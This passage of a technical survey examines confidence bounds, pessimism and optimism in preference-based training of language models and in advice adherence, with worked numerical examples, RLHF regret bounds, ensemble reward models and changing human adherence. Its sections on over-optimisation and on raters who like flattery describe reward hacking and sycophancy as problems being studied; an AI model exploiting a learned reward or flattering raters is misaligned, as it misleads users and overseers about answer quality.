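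The third step depends heavily on γ. If the person ignores the future, the same choices imply that X earns 1.39 instead of 0.79. The method takes γ as given, and the confidence bounds don't account for error in γ.

Setting one action's value to zero in every state can also change the best policy if the person is short-sighted, although Li and colleagues write that this assumption does not affect their analysis. It is harmless for a person with γ = 1, because raising all the action values in a state changes the recovered rewards by amounts that cancel over the episode. But suppose someone with γ = 0 chooses X over Y only 20% of the time, so X's reward is −1.39 if Y's is zero. With B also at zero, X followed by A earns −0.54 in total, so Y is better. If A and B really earn 1 more each, the person's choices stay the same, but X followed by A earns 0.46 and is the best plan.

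If the record covers the situations that the best policy reaches, the theorem bounds the suboptimality by a constant times

(1 + γ)·|A|·d^(3/2)·H²·e^H·√(ln(dHn/δ)/n),

where |A| is the number of actions and n the number of recorded episodes. The record doesn't have to cover anything else. The factor e^H comes from the second step, because action values can be as large as H and inverting the choice probabilities then magnifies errors exponentially. At H = 10, with all factors other than H²e^H/√n set to 1, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 49 billion episodes. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the exponential.

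### Can the data cover a much better policy?

All these guarantees compare the policy that planning produces with a policy that the data cover. The main objection is that, for a language model, a policy worth reaching may differ too much from the one that produced the data for the data to cover it.

Ye and colleagues make this objection to their own bound, which also comes from a pessimistic planner. They cite training runs in which the new model gave its answers, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times the probability that the initial model gave them. They also measured an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". If the coefficient were e^25 instead of 1, the number of comparisons in the earlier example of their bound would rise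 from 32,000 to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

These ratios overstate the problem if the same simple reward model applies to all answers. The coefficient of Zhan and colleagues can be far smaller than the ratio of probabilities, because it depends only on whether the data determine the reward differences that matter. In the accuracy-and-warmth example, an answer that the old model would never have written is still well covered if it differs from the reference mainly in accuracy. But this holds only if a small set of features determines the reward, which a large neural network does not guarantee. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues also means that a better method cannot make up for poor coverage in the same data.

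With poor coverage, a pessimistic planner is still guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy, but not to be near-optimal. To do much better, the system must collect more preferences as it improves, as Ye and colleagues propose. In each round of their online algorithm, one policy plays the best strategy under the current estimate, and a second policy selects answers whose comparison with the first policy's answers is most uncertain. The number of rounds needed depends on the complexity of the class of preference functions, measured by a quantity related to the eluder dimension, rather than on the coverage of an initial dataset.

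In their experiment, three rounds of a practical version produced a 7-billion-parameter model that beat the one trained on fixed data in 78% of comparisons judged by another language model. This supports collecting new data, but the online method also used more preference judgments, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference.

### Worst-case adherence

Pessimism is also useful when it is uncertain how a person will respond to advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, so adherence can be low. Their model is consistent with several accounts of how people decide whether to follow advice, including an adversarial one, and they extend it to cases where the adherence level is uncertain.

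Suppose the adherence level θ in the model can lie anywhere in an interval, separately for each situation. Recommending an action is worth θF + (1 − θ)I, where F is the value of taking that action and I is the value of acting out of habit. Since I is an average over actions, the best action's F is at least I. The worst case for the best recommendation is therefore the lower end of the interval, so the planner can set every θ to its lower end and run the ordinary recursion once.

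This is consistent with the example of the doctor who mishandles the follow-up to a new treatment, where the lowest value of the advice came from mixing the two ends. The mixture is needed to evaluate a *given* policy, which may recommend something harmful. A pessimistic planner never selects a harmful recommendation. With θ between 0.564 and 0.836, it recommends the established treatment, which the doctor would use anyway, and earns 0.5.

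A planner can always recommend what the person would do out of habit, which gives the same value at every θ. Pessimistic advice is therefore never worse than no advice as long as the intervals are correct, but it may miss an improvement. For example, if the doctor follows 97% of recommendations, the new treatment is worth 0.02 more than habit, but a Hoeffding interval excludes the break-even level of 0.95 only after about 4,600 observations.

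In Chen and colleagues' model, the same shortcut works unless people react against advice.

### Rewards that nobody can observe

Optimism works because trying an option reveals its value. In some tasks, trying an option may never reveal its value, for example when a tutoring program can see a student's work in class but not at home. *Monitored Markov decision processes* formally model this situation. The system acts as usual but learns the reward only when a separate monitor reports it, and for some actions the monitor may never do so.

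Suppose a class exercise is certain to be worth 6.5, and a home exercise is worth something between 0 and 10 that the program will never observe. The upper bound for the home exercise stays at 10, so an optimistic planner assigns it every time. If its true value is 4, the planner loses 2.5 in every episode, and its regret grows in proportion to T instead of √T. The usual proof of √T regret fails because assigning the home exercise doesn't narrow its interval.

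A pessimistic planner assigns the class exercise. It is sure to earn 6.5, and no other choice has a higher worst-case value. If the home exercise is excellent, the planner may earn up to 3.5 less per episode than it would have by assigning that exercise.

Pure pessimism would be a mistake if the reward had merely not been observed yet, so the planner has to try the home exercise often enough to find out whether the monitor ever reports on it. It can start out optimistic about getting a report, and assume the lowest possible reward only after many attempts have produced no report.

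### Searching with upper bounds, returning with lower bounds

Ma and colleagues use both upper and lower bounds to choose among K recommendations for drivers. For T rounds, their system uses the upper bounds to select which stored responses to query. It then returns the recommendation with the highest saved lower bound. The store adds random noise to each response to protect privacy, and the system corrects for the average effect of the noise.

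If the bounds hold, the best recommendation is never better than the upper bound of the one that the system queries. The shortfall of the returned recommendation is therefore at most the distance between the upper and lower bounds in *any* round, including the round where that distance was smallest. The smallest distance is at most the average, which gives

expected loss of the returned recommendation − lowest expected loss ≤ 2D·b·√(2G/(T ln 2)).

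D is the difference between the largest and smallest possible losses. The multiplier b sets the width of the bounds, and it rises with the privacy noise and falls with the number of responses per query. G limits how much T queries can reveal and is at most (K/2)·ln(1 + T/K).

The simulation has a car travelling at 23 metres per second, 35 metres behind another. The system recommends one of five accelerations, from −1 to 1 metre per second squared. If drivers always complied, recommending 0.5 would be best. But with 45% compliance, the simulated drivers respond to that recommendation by braking at −1 in 38.5% of cases. Recommending 0.5 then has an expected loss of 1.02, compared with 0.92 for recommending no acceleration.

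Ma and colleagues report that their algorithm had low regret and outperformed a system that ignores compliance. Their response probabilities imply that it can outperform that system only at the two lower compliance levels, 45% and 65%, because recommending 0.5 is already optimal at 80% and 90%. At 80%, recommending 0.5 is better than recommending no acceleration by only 0.003, so the algorithm often had trouble identifying the best option, but choosing the wrong one of these two added almost no regret. More privacy noise led to higher regret.

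The regret bound does not explain this performance. With T = 100 and K = 5, the bound is 0.99 even without the noise term in b, which exceeds the most any recommendation can lose, D = 0.47. The theorem also assumes that the stored responses exactly match the drivers' true response probabilities. The researchers constructed their 3.2 million records per recommendation to meet this assumption. With only 100 real records per recommendation, Hoeffding's inequality would allow an additional shortfall of up to about 0.15, which repeated queries to the same records could not reduce.

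A known limit on non-compliance can make some of the queries unnecessary. Suppose that at most a fraction k of drivers ignore any recommendation, and let Δ be the extra loss from an acceleration compared with the best one, if drivers carry it out. The system can discard that acceleration before looking at any data if

(1 − k)·Δ > k·D.

Under this condition, the recommendation is worse than 0.5 even if everyone who ignores it chooses the best acceleration and everyone who ignores a recommendation of 0.5 chooses the worst. In the simulation, k = 0.35 eliminates one of the five options, k = 0.2 eliminates two, and k = 0.1 leaves only 0.5. Discarding options in advance made learning faster.

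The limit has to be correct because later data cannot restore a discarded option. If the system used k = 0.1 while only 65% of drivers complied, it would recommend 0.5 without making any queries and lose 0.044 each time.

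## Do language models trained on preferences need explicit bounds?

Developers usually train language models on preferences without confidence bounds. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons and maximise the fitted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model before preference training. Papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that this penalty can partly replace explicit bounds. Their guarantees are weaker for the light penalties that developers tend to use, and most of their constants grow exponentially as the penalty gets lighter.

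### The penalised objective

For each prompt x, the policy π maximises

E[r(x, a)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average E is over answers a drawn from π, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over the same answers. In this section, β is the weight of the penalty unless stated otherwise. Chen, Chi and colleagues give the solution:

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this formula, the objective for any policy π can be rewritten as β ln Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The KL term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

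Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. The best policy gives the good answer 45% of the time when β = 0.5 and 99.96% of the time when β = 0.1, but the bad answer's probability stays above zero for any positive β.

The same is true of an answer that only looks bad. If early comparisons wrongly suggest that the good answer's reward is *lower* by 1, a policy with β = 0.5 still gives it about once in 70 answers, so people keep judging it and the estimate can recover. Without the penalty, the policy would drop the answer, and the learner might need an exploration bonus to return to it.

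This protection fades quickly as β falls. With β = 0.02, the policy would give the underrated answer with probability 2 × 10⁻²³. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained in this way. The protection depends on the range of the rewards divided by β, so a range wider than 1 would weaken it further.

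The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the estimated rewards. If the estimates are off by e(a), the policy based on them falls short of the best objective by about Var(e)/(2β), where the variance is over the policy's answers. In the example with β = 0.5, the loss is 0.0095 if the reward gap is estimated as 0.8 instead of 1, and 0.0024 if it is estimated as 0.9, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Since errors shrink like 1/√n with n comparisons, losses shrink like 1/n, and their sum over T rounds grows like ln T instead of √T.

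### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turn this into an algorithm with no bounds. In each round, it draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and a person compares them. It refits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that would be best if the fitted reward were correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is of order

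e^(1/β)·d·ln(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is a version of the eluder dimension. The proof relies on the fact that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy the algorithm might adopt gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover all the other policies too, up to that factor.

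The theorem assumes that the candidates include the true reward, that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and that the algorithm finds the exact maximum-likelihood fit. A similar theorem covers preferences with no underlying reward.

For a fixed dataset, the same approach comes within ε of the best objective under the Bradley–Terry model if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·C·ln(N/δ)/ε.

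C is the largest ratio of how often the reference policy would produce a pair of answers to how often the data contain it. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the formula requires about 12,000 comparisons at β = 1, 180,000 at β = 0.5 and 8 trillion at β = 0.1.

A bound that grows as 1/ε is smaller than the usual 1/ε² bound only if ε is small enough to outweigh the constants. For general preferences with β = 1, the greedy bound of Wu and colleagues requires 9.5 million comparisons in the same example. The pessimistic bound of Ye and colleagues, described earlier, requires 32,000 if its coverage coefficient is also 1. The greedy bound is smaller only when ε is below about 0.0003. This comparison is rough because the two coefficients measure coverage of different policies.

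Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible answers and β = 1. Greedy sampling had nearly the same regret as methods with an exploration bonus, though slightly higher in later rounds. At β = 1, the factor e^(1/β) is only about 2.7, so the simulations provide little evidence about the light penalties for which the theory predicts problems.

The regret compares each policy with the best *penalised* policy, which at β = 0.5 gives the good answer only 45% of the time in the example above. A developer who cares only about reward would count the other 55% as a loss, which the regret leaves out. Raising that 45% to 90% would require β = 0.23, and e^(1/β) would then be 81. If the good answer were better by only 0.1, reaching 90% would require β = 0.023, and the factor would be about 10¹⁹.

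### A total loss that stops growing

A developer may want the learned reward only for picking the best answer. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures the loss from this use with *temperature-zero regret*, the reward lost by choosing the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest. Under the paper's conditions, the expected total regret stays below a constant, however many rounds the learning lasts. With a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, the expected regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

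The total can stop growing once the estimates are accurate enough for the learner to rank the right answer first, because only the top-ranked answer counts. The measure excludes the answers that people judge during training, which still come from the randomised policy.

Kang requires that the candidate rewards include the true one and form a compact set (closed and bounded), that each is continuous in the answer, and that the algorithm finds the exact best fit. *Every* candidate must also rank one answer above all others by at least a fixed margin, for almost every prompt.

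This last condition is restrictive. If two candidates disagree about the best answer and one can gradually change into the other without leaving the set, some candidate along the way must have two answers tied for first place, which the condition forbids. A set such as all weighted sums with weights in a ball can therefore meet the condition only if all its members agree on the best answer, and then there is nothing to learn. The theorem is informative for sets made up of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidates.

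The constant also depends strongly on β. When people compare two answers at a time, it grows at least as fast as e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. If B = 1, β = 1, and any candidate with the wrong best answer has an expected log-loss at least 0.1 above the true reward's, the bound still allows the largest possible loss in more than 400 million rounds. Halving β multiplies this number by about 3,000.

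In Kang's simulations, the learner did far better than that. With six answers, five features per answer and 1/β set to 1, 2 or 3, the loss per round was close to zero well before round 100. Kang chose a problem in which the best answer always led by at least 0.27, and by 1.9 on average. The set of candidate rewards did not meet the margin condition, so the theorem cannot explain the fast learning in the simulations.

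### Other preferences and other penalties

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential factor with a condition on the data. In its model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ list the answers' features and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this model can represent cyclic preferences.

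Their result holds for any *strongly convex* penalty, one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. With such a penalty, an opponent's best reply to a nearly unbeatable policy is close to that policy. Errors in Θ mostly cancel when two policies are this similar, because the estimated matrix has the same antisymmetry as the true one. The remaining error is on the order of the squared error in Θ, as in the KL case.

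For greedy sampling, the regret is at most of order

(1/β)·d⁴·(ln T)²/C_min, or d²·√(T/C_min)·ln T if that is smaller.

Here d is the number of features, and the formula leaves out a factor for the slope of the link function. The bound grows only like 1/β, and as β approaches zero the √T bound applies instead. The guarantee requires an exploration policy whose answers cover every direction of feature space, and C_min measures how well they do so. The first answer in each comparison comes from the greedy policy. The second always comes from the exploration policy and is not counted in the regret, so the method explores deliberately without using a bonus. With ten features, the best possible C_min, β = 1 and all unstated constants set to 1, the bound exceeds a loss of 1 per round for about the first 30 million rounds.

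Lee, Hong and colleagues also calculate that, for this preference model, the earlier proof by Wu and colleagues gives an exponential factor of e^(9/β), which is about 8,000 at β = 1.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* keeps the Bradley–Terry model and changes the penalty to an f-divergence, a family that includes KL. The analysis requires a penalty under which the best policy gives every answer a positive probability. This excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence, which can reduce an answer's probability to zero.

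With an exploration bonus, the regret is of order (1/β)·c·d·ln(NT/δ). The constant c is 1 for KL and less than 1 for a mixture of KL and chi-squared. For forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the new policy's, c is the largest factor by which any candidate policy raises an answer's probability.

The same paper proposes a method with no bonus. It chooses answers whose probability would change most if their estimated reward changed slightly. With the KL penalty, these answers follow the current policy's distribution exactly, so part of the method is ordinary greedy sampling. But in at least half of the rounds, it draws one answer from a version of the policy tilted towards high rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. The paper proves that the method's shortfall shrinks like 1/T, but only in the limit of large T. In simulations with ten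 answers, this method did best. Plain greedy sampling was competitive, though the paper proves no guarantee for it.

### What a bonus can add

With the KL penalty, the bonus reduces the dependence on β from e^(1/β) to 1/β. To see why, suppose one answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's, but the reference policy produces it with probability e^(−25), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. With β = 0.02, the best policy gives this answer almost every time, and a policy that never gives it loses 0.5 per round. Greedy sampling from the reference policy would need about 36 billion rounds to produce the answer once, unless the reward model generalizes to it from other answers. An optimistic learner with the answer among its candidates assigns it the highest reward the data allow and tries it immediately.

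When the penalty is heavy, greedy sampling loses much less by missing a rare good answer, because the objective itself discourages rare answers. At β = 0.5, an answer that is better by 1 and has a reference probability of 1% raises the best achievable objective by only 0.03.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to combine the KL penalty with explicit uncertainty. Its online algorithm pairs a main policy, which is greedy with respect to the fitted reward, with a second policy that seeks uncertain comparisons. Ye and colleagues later used the same pairing. The second policy may differ from the main one only as much as the uncertainty justifies. If existing data cover the best policy well, the reference policy can replace the second one.

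Computing an ellipsoid's width is impractical for a large neural network, so two methods from 2024 put the bonus into the training loss. *Value-incentivized preference optimization* (VPO) fits a reward to the comparisons but also favours rewards under which the best policy would do well. Chen, Chi and colleagues derive its loss. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives r = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z. The best achievable objective is β ln Z. To remove the unknown constant in the reward, VPO subtracts the average reward under a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal, which leaves

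−β·E_cal[ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))].

The normaliser Z, which nobody can compute for a language model, cancels out. The final loss is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss plus a term that lowers the probability of answers typical of π_cal. Reversing the sign of this term raises those probabilities and gives a pessimistic method for use on fixed data. XPO, described earlier, is similar, but it uses the reference policy as π_cal and samples one of the two answers from it.

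VPO puts the bonus in the loss, but its regret bound still contains an exponential factor. For linear rewards, the bound grows like √T and the factor is e^(2R + R/β), where R is the reward range. For R = 1, the factor is about 20 at β = 1, about 163,000 at β = 0.1 and about 4 × 10²² at β = 0.02.

### Which comparisons to request

Li and Yan prove that VPO can actually incur part of this exponential. In their first example, answer A has reward 1, answers B and C have reward 0, and the calibration policy mostly gives A. VPO draws both answers from its current policy. If the first comparison is between B and C, the data contain no information about either answer's reward relative to A, so the bonus favours B and C. The next comparison is then almost certainly between B and C again, which adds no information about A. With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 per round for e^(R/β)/2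 rounds.

Drawing the second answer from a fixed calibration policy, as XPO does, avoids this trap but can bring back the weak-opponent problem that SE-POPO was designed to solve. Li and Yan prove that this method can also lose a constant amount per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with R.

Both results show that a bonus helps only if the comparisons it leads to reduce the uncertainty that produced it. They concern only learners with a bonus, so they do not show that greedy sampling would fail in the same examples, or that every bonus must fail. To make the comparisons reduce that uncertainty, Li and Yan update the calibration policy in every round and compare an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. For a finite set of answers to a single prompt, and under an assumption that relates the reference policy to people's preferences, regret grows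 like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. The exponent is 0.505 at β = 0.02 and 0.67 at β = 1, so this guarantee is best for light penalties, where the guarantees for greedy sampling are weakest.

The table shows how the online guarantees depend on T and β, for rewards in a range of length 1.

| Method | Growth with T | Dependence on β | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
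| Greedy sampling, Bradley–Terry | ln T | e^(1/β) | One answer always from the reference policy |
| Greedy sampling, top answer only | None | At least e^(8B/β) | Margin for every candidate reward |
| Greedy sampling, bilinear preferences | (ln T)² | 1/β | Second answer from an exploration policy |
| Explicit bonus, KL penalty | ln T | 1/β | Learner can compute the uncertainty |
| VPO | √T | e^(2 + 1/β) | Linear reward, fixed calibration policy |
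| Updated calibration policy | T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | In the exponent of T | Finite set of answers, no prompts |

The two bounds that grow like ln T also contain a complexity measure that can add another logarithm of T.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Like Zhu and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues subtract the ellipsoid's width for the policy's average features when the data are fixed. They also offer a version that subtracts a width for each answer separately. This version has a looser bound, but developers can pass the reduced reward to standard training software.

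*Chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets a similar effect by changing the penalty. Let e be the error in the estimated reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |e| under a new policy is at most

√(1 + χ²) × the root-mean-square of e under the reference policy,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. If the data come from the reference policy, the second factor is something the data can control. Penalising χ² therefore resembles subtracting the width of a confidence interval for the policy's value.

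KL divergence limits this error much less tightly than χ² divergence does. If a policy raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but √(1 + χ²) is about 10, so the policy's average error could be ten times the typical error in the data.

χPO penalises KL and χ² together. In DPO's loss, it replaces the logarithm of z = π/π_ref with z + ln z, and clips the result so that no implied reward difference is too large. At β = 0.02 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty can raise an answer's probability at most 47-fold. Under KL alone, the limit is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

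This argument fails if the data come from somewhere other than the reference policy, as they do when developers reuse public datasets. Staying close to the reference policy doesn't help if the data contain almost nothing about the answers that policy gives. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a problem with three answers in which the data cover the best answer well but contain only one comparison with a poor one. If the poor answer wins by luck, DPO raises its probability. However large the dataset is, the final policy has at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. The same happens with χPO when β is at most 1/3. In a second problem, the initial model is already the best available, and one unlucky loss for a good answer makes the trained model worse.

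Their remedy has two parts. The first maximises the worst-case reward over candidates that fit the data, and adds an entropy term that gives different answers different weights. The second gradually changes the preference labels so that untrustworthy comparisons stop affecting training.

### Mean minus variance

Many developers who want pessimism train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat the models' disagreement as uncertainty. They then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

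Let p be a probability distribution that describes the uncertainty about one answer's reward. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β·KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p).

Let M = E_p[e^(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p·e^(−r/β). Rearranging the terms shows that the total equals β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β ln M. The first term is zero when Q = Q*, so the pessimistic reward is

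−β ln E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then M = e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2β). In general, the pessimistic reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest reward that p allows as β shrinks toward zero. For an ensemble, that lowest reward is the lowest score.

In the accuracy-and-warmth data, the more accurate answer has an estimated advantage of 0.405 over the reference, with a variance of about 0.0004. The warmer answer has an estimated advantage of 0.847, with a variance of about 0.048 because its estimate uses only 100 comparisons. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.40 for accuracy and 0.61 for warmth, so the planner chooses the warmer answer. At β = 0.02, it gives 0.39 for accuracy and −0.34 for warmth, so the planner chooses the more accurate one. The choice changes at about β = 0.053.

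The ellipsoid's lower bounds favoured accuracy for any β because they came from δ and the data. The penalty σ²/(2β) does not depend on δ. It equals σ/(2β) standard deviations, or 1.1 for the warmer answer at β = 0.1, while a one-sided 95% Gaussian bound requires 1.64. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and the penalty amounts to fewer standard deviations. The formula describes a sensible attitude to risk, but it does not give a confidence bound with a fixed failure probability.

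The Gaussian version can also be a poor approximation when an ensemble's scores form separate clusters. For example, eight of ten reward models might give an answer a score of 1, while the other two detect a problem and give it −1.

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |
| 0.02 | −0.97 | −17.2 |

At β = 1, the Gaussian version is too optimistic because it doesn't account for the skew in the scores. At the lower values of β, it falls far below −1, although none of the ten models gives a score that low.

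Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few models. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five models. They acknowledge that the adversary's β and the policy penalty's β play different roles and need not be equal. The formula also doesn't settle whether a system should be pessimistic, because a Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads to the opposite sign, μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty.

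### Experiments with approximate bounds

Ensembles address *over-optimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the quality of the answers stops improving or declines. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment and tracking how its scores diverged from the learned reward.

According to Hahami and colleagues, two studies from 2024 found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues found that two pessimistic rules, taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, did better than taking the average alone. But Eisenstein and colleagues observed that the models in an ensemble can share the same mistakes, and that the lowest score can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. If all ten models in an ensemble overrate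 long answers, their scores agree, so the variance is small and the penalty does little to stop the policy from favouring long answers.

In tests on language models with several datasets and set-ups, Rashidinejad and Tian's combined method improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, both public tests. These gains reflect the changing labels as well as the worst-case reward. Earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the iterative method of Xiong and colleagues had a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of many larger models. That result supports collecting new preferences during training, but it does not isolate the effect of accounting for uncertainty.

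Evidence for bonuses during online training is weaker. In the experiment with SE-POPO described earlier, XPO's win rate on held-out prompts was barely higher than that of iterative DPO, which has no bonus. Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding which judge to use. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues that sends a comparison to a stronger and more expensive judge when the reward model's uncertainty is high.

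These experiments measured regret, over-optimisation or benchmark scores, none of which shows how often an approximate interval contains the true reward. A penalty can improve a model's answers even if the intervals it is based on are wrong, especially when researchers tune the size of the penalty to the benchmark. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned multiple of the variance may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty.

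If the true reward behaved like an eleventh draw from the same source as the ensemble's ten scores, it would fall below all ten about 9% of the time, and the lowest score would be a lower bound with that failure rate. There is no reason to expect this when the reward models are trained on the same comparisons. Researchers could test the ensemble directly by asking many people to judge the same held-out pairs and counting how often the observed share of preferences falls within the interval that the ensemble implies, allowing for sampling error in that share.

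## When do the high-probability guarantees fail?

A bound can be wrong because the data were unrepresentative by chance or because an assumption behind the calculation is false. The failure probability δ limits only the first risk. If an assumption is false, nearly every interval can miss the true response probability.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the assumptions are false. At δ = 0.05, the chance of a wrong bound is then at most about 15%. Cutting δ to 0.0005 lowers that maximum only to about 10%.

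Besides conditions on how the learner collects data, how well the data cover a policy and whether people react against advice, the guarantees rest on four assumptions about responses:

- *Response probabilities stay fixed* while the data come in.
- *The model class contains the truth.* For comparisons, this usually means that some set of rewards reproduces every response probability through the Bradley–Terry formula.
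- *The limit on rewards is correct.* Suppose a planner assumes that rewards differ by at most 1, but the true gap between two answers is 2. People prefer the better answer 88% of the time, yet the fitted probability can never exceed 73%.
- *Responses reflect what the planner is meant to maximise.* If raters like flattery, more ratings only make the system more certain that flattery is good.

### When adherence changes

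Suppose a person follows a piece of advice with probability θ, which is 0.7 the first 5,000 times and 0.5 the next 5,000 times. The observed share will be close to 0.6, and the Hoeffding interval at δ = 0.05 will be about 0.586 to 0.614, which contains neither value of θ. Hoeffding's inequality still holds when independent answers have different probabilities, but it then bounds the average probability, and the planner needs the current one. A smaller δ would not help, since the interval would include 0.5 only if δ were about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷ or less.

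If adherence stays at 0.5, new answers gradually outweigh the old ones, but the interval does not contain 0.5 until there are about 540,000 answers in total. If adherence keeps changing, the interval may never contain its current value.

The error affects both optimistic and pessimistic planning. In the ten-step chain task, where the first refusal ends the episode, the pessimistic planner's lower bound after 10,000 answers is 1.41, which is higher than the true value of 1.00 at θ = 0.5.

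An optimistic planner reacts late to a drop in adherence. In the running example, advice is worth 10θ and silence is worth 6.5. With the time-uniform interval, the planner gives the advice about 2,800 more times after the drop and loses about 4,200 in total. If it had discarded the first 5,000 answers, it would have stopped after about 120 more times. A recovery in adherence can be worse, because a planner that has already gone silent never detects it.

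There is good evidence that people's adherence changes. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reports an experiment with 294 participants in which people who received one inaccurate piece of advice trusted the adviser less (η² = 0.141) and intended to rely on it less (η² = 0.117) than people who received only accurate advice. An η² of 0.141 means that the error accounts for about 14% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors. The experiment did not measure whether people followed later advice, but if behaviour follows intentions, an optimistic planner's early mistakes could lower the adherence level it is trying to learn.

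Human response probabilities can also change slowly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, describes *alert fatigue*, in which physicians respond less to a type of alert the more often they see it. At two large medical centres, physicians overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so adherence fell from 16.7% to 12.4%. Changes in the alerts may have contributed to this fall.

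Errors do not always stop people from following advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with 34 participants, mostly nurses, used two series of 21 cases, each with its first incorrect recommendation at case 5. When the recommendation was correct again at case 17, 25 participants accepted it in one series and 28 in the other. Adherence can also change because people learn the task. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) observed that people in a market game first followed an algorithm's advice on how much to produce, then adjusted as they learned the game. *Algorithm Augmented Work* found that the most experienced workers rejected algorithmic advice because they felt more accountable for its consequences. This result compares different people, so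 it does not show that a person's adherence falls with experience.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that trials of algorithmic assistance have usually ignored such adaptation. They propose an experimental design that measures it.

Pooled adherence, the share of all advice that people follow, can change even if they respond to correct and incorrect advice at the same rates as before. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 participants accepted 85.5% of correct advice and 45.2% of incorrect advice. At these rates, pooled adherence would be 81% for a system that is right 90% of the time and 69% for one that is right 60% of the time. An update to the system can therefore make old adherence data misleading. Adherence also varies with what the system recommends. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*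 (2025) found in a pricing experiment that people followed recommendations of one price 50% to 79% of the time and recommendations of another less often. Chen and colleagues' model allows for such differences by using a separate θ for each state and piece of advice, but a planner that pools the counts to reduce the data it needs no longer accounts for them.

### Forgetting old answers

A *sliding window* keeps only the latest W answers. It reduces the error from outdated answers, but the interval can no longer shrink indefinitely.

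Suppose θ changes by at most v per answer. The average of θ over a window of the last W answers then differs from the current θ by at most about vW/2. The Hoeffding half-width at δ = 0.05 is 1.36/√W, and the sum of the two is smallest at W = (1.36/v)^(2/3). If θ can fall by 0.2 over 10,000 answers, the best window holds about 1,660 answers and gives an interval of ±0.050. If θ were constant, using all 10,000 answers would give ±0.014.

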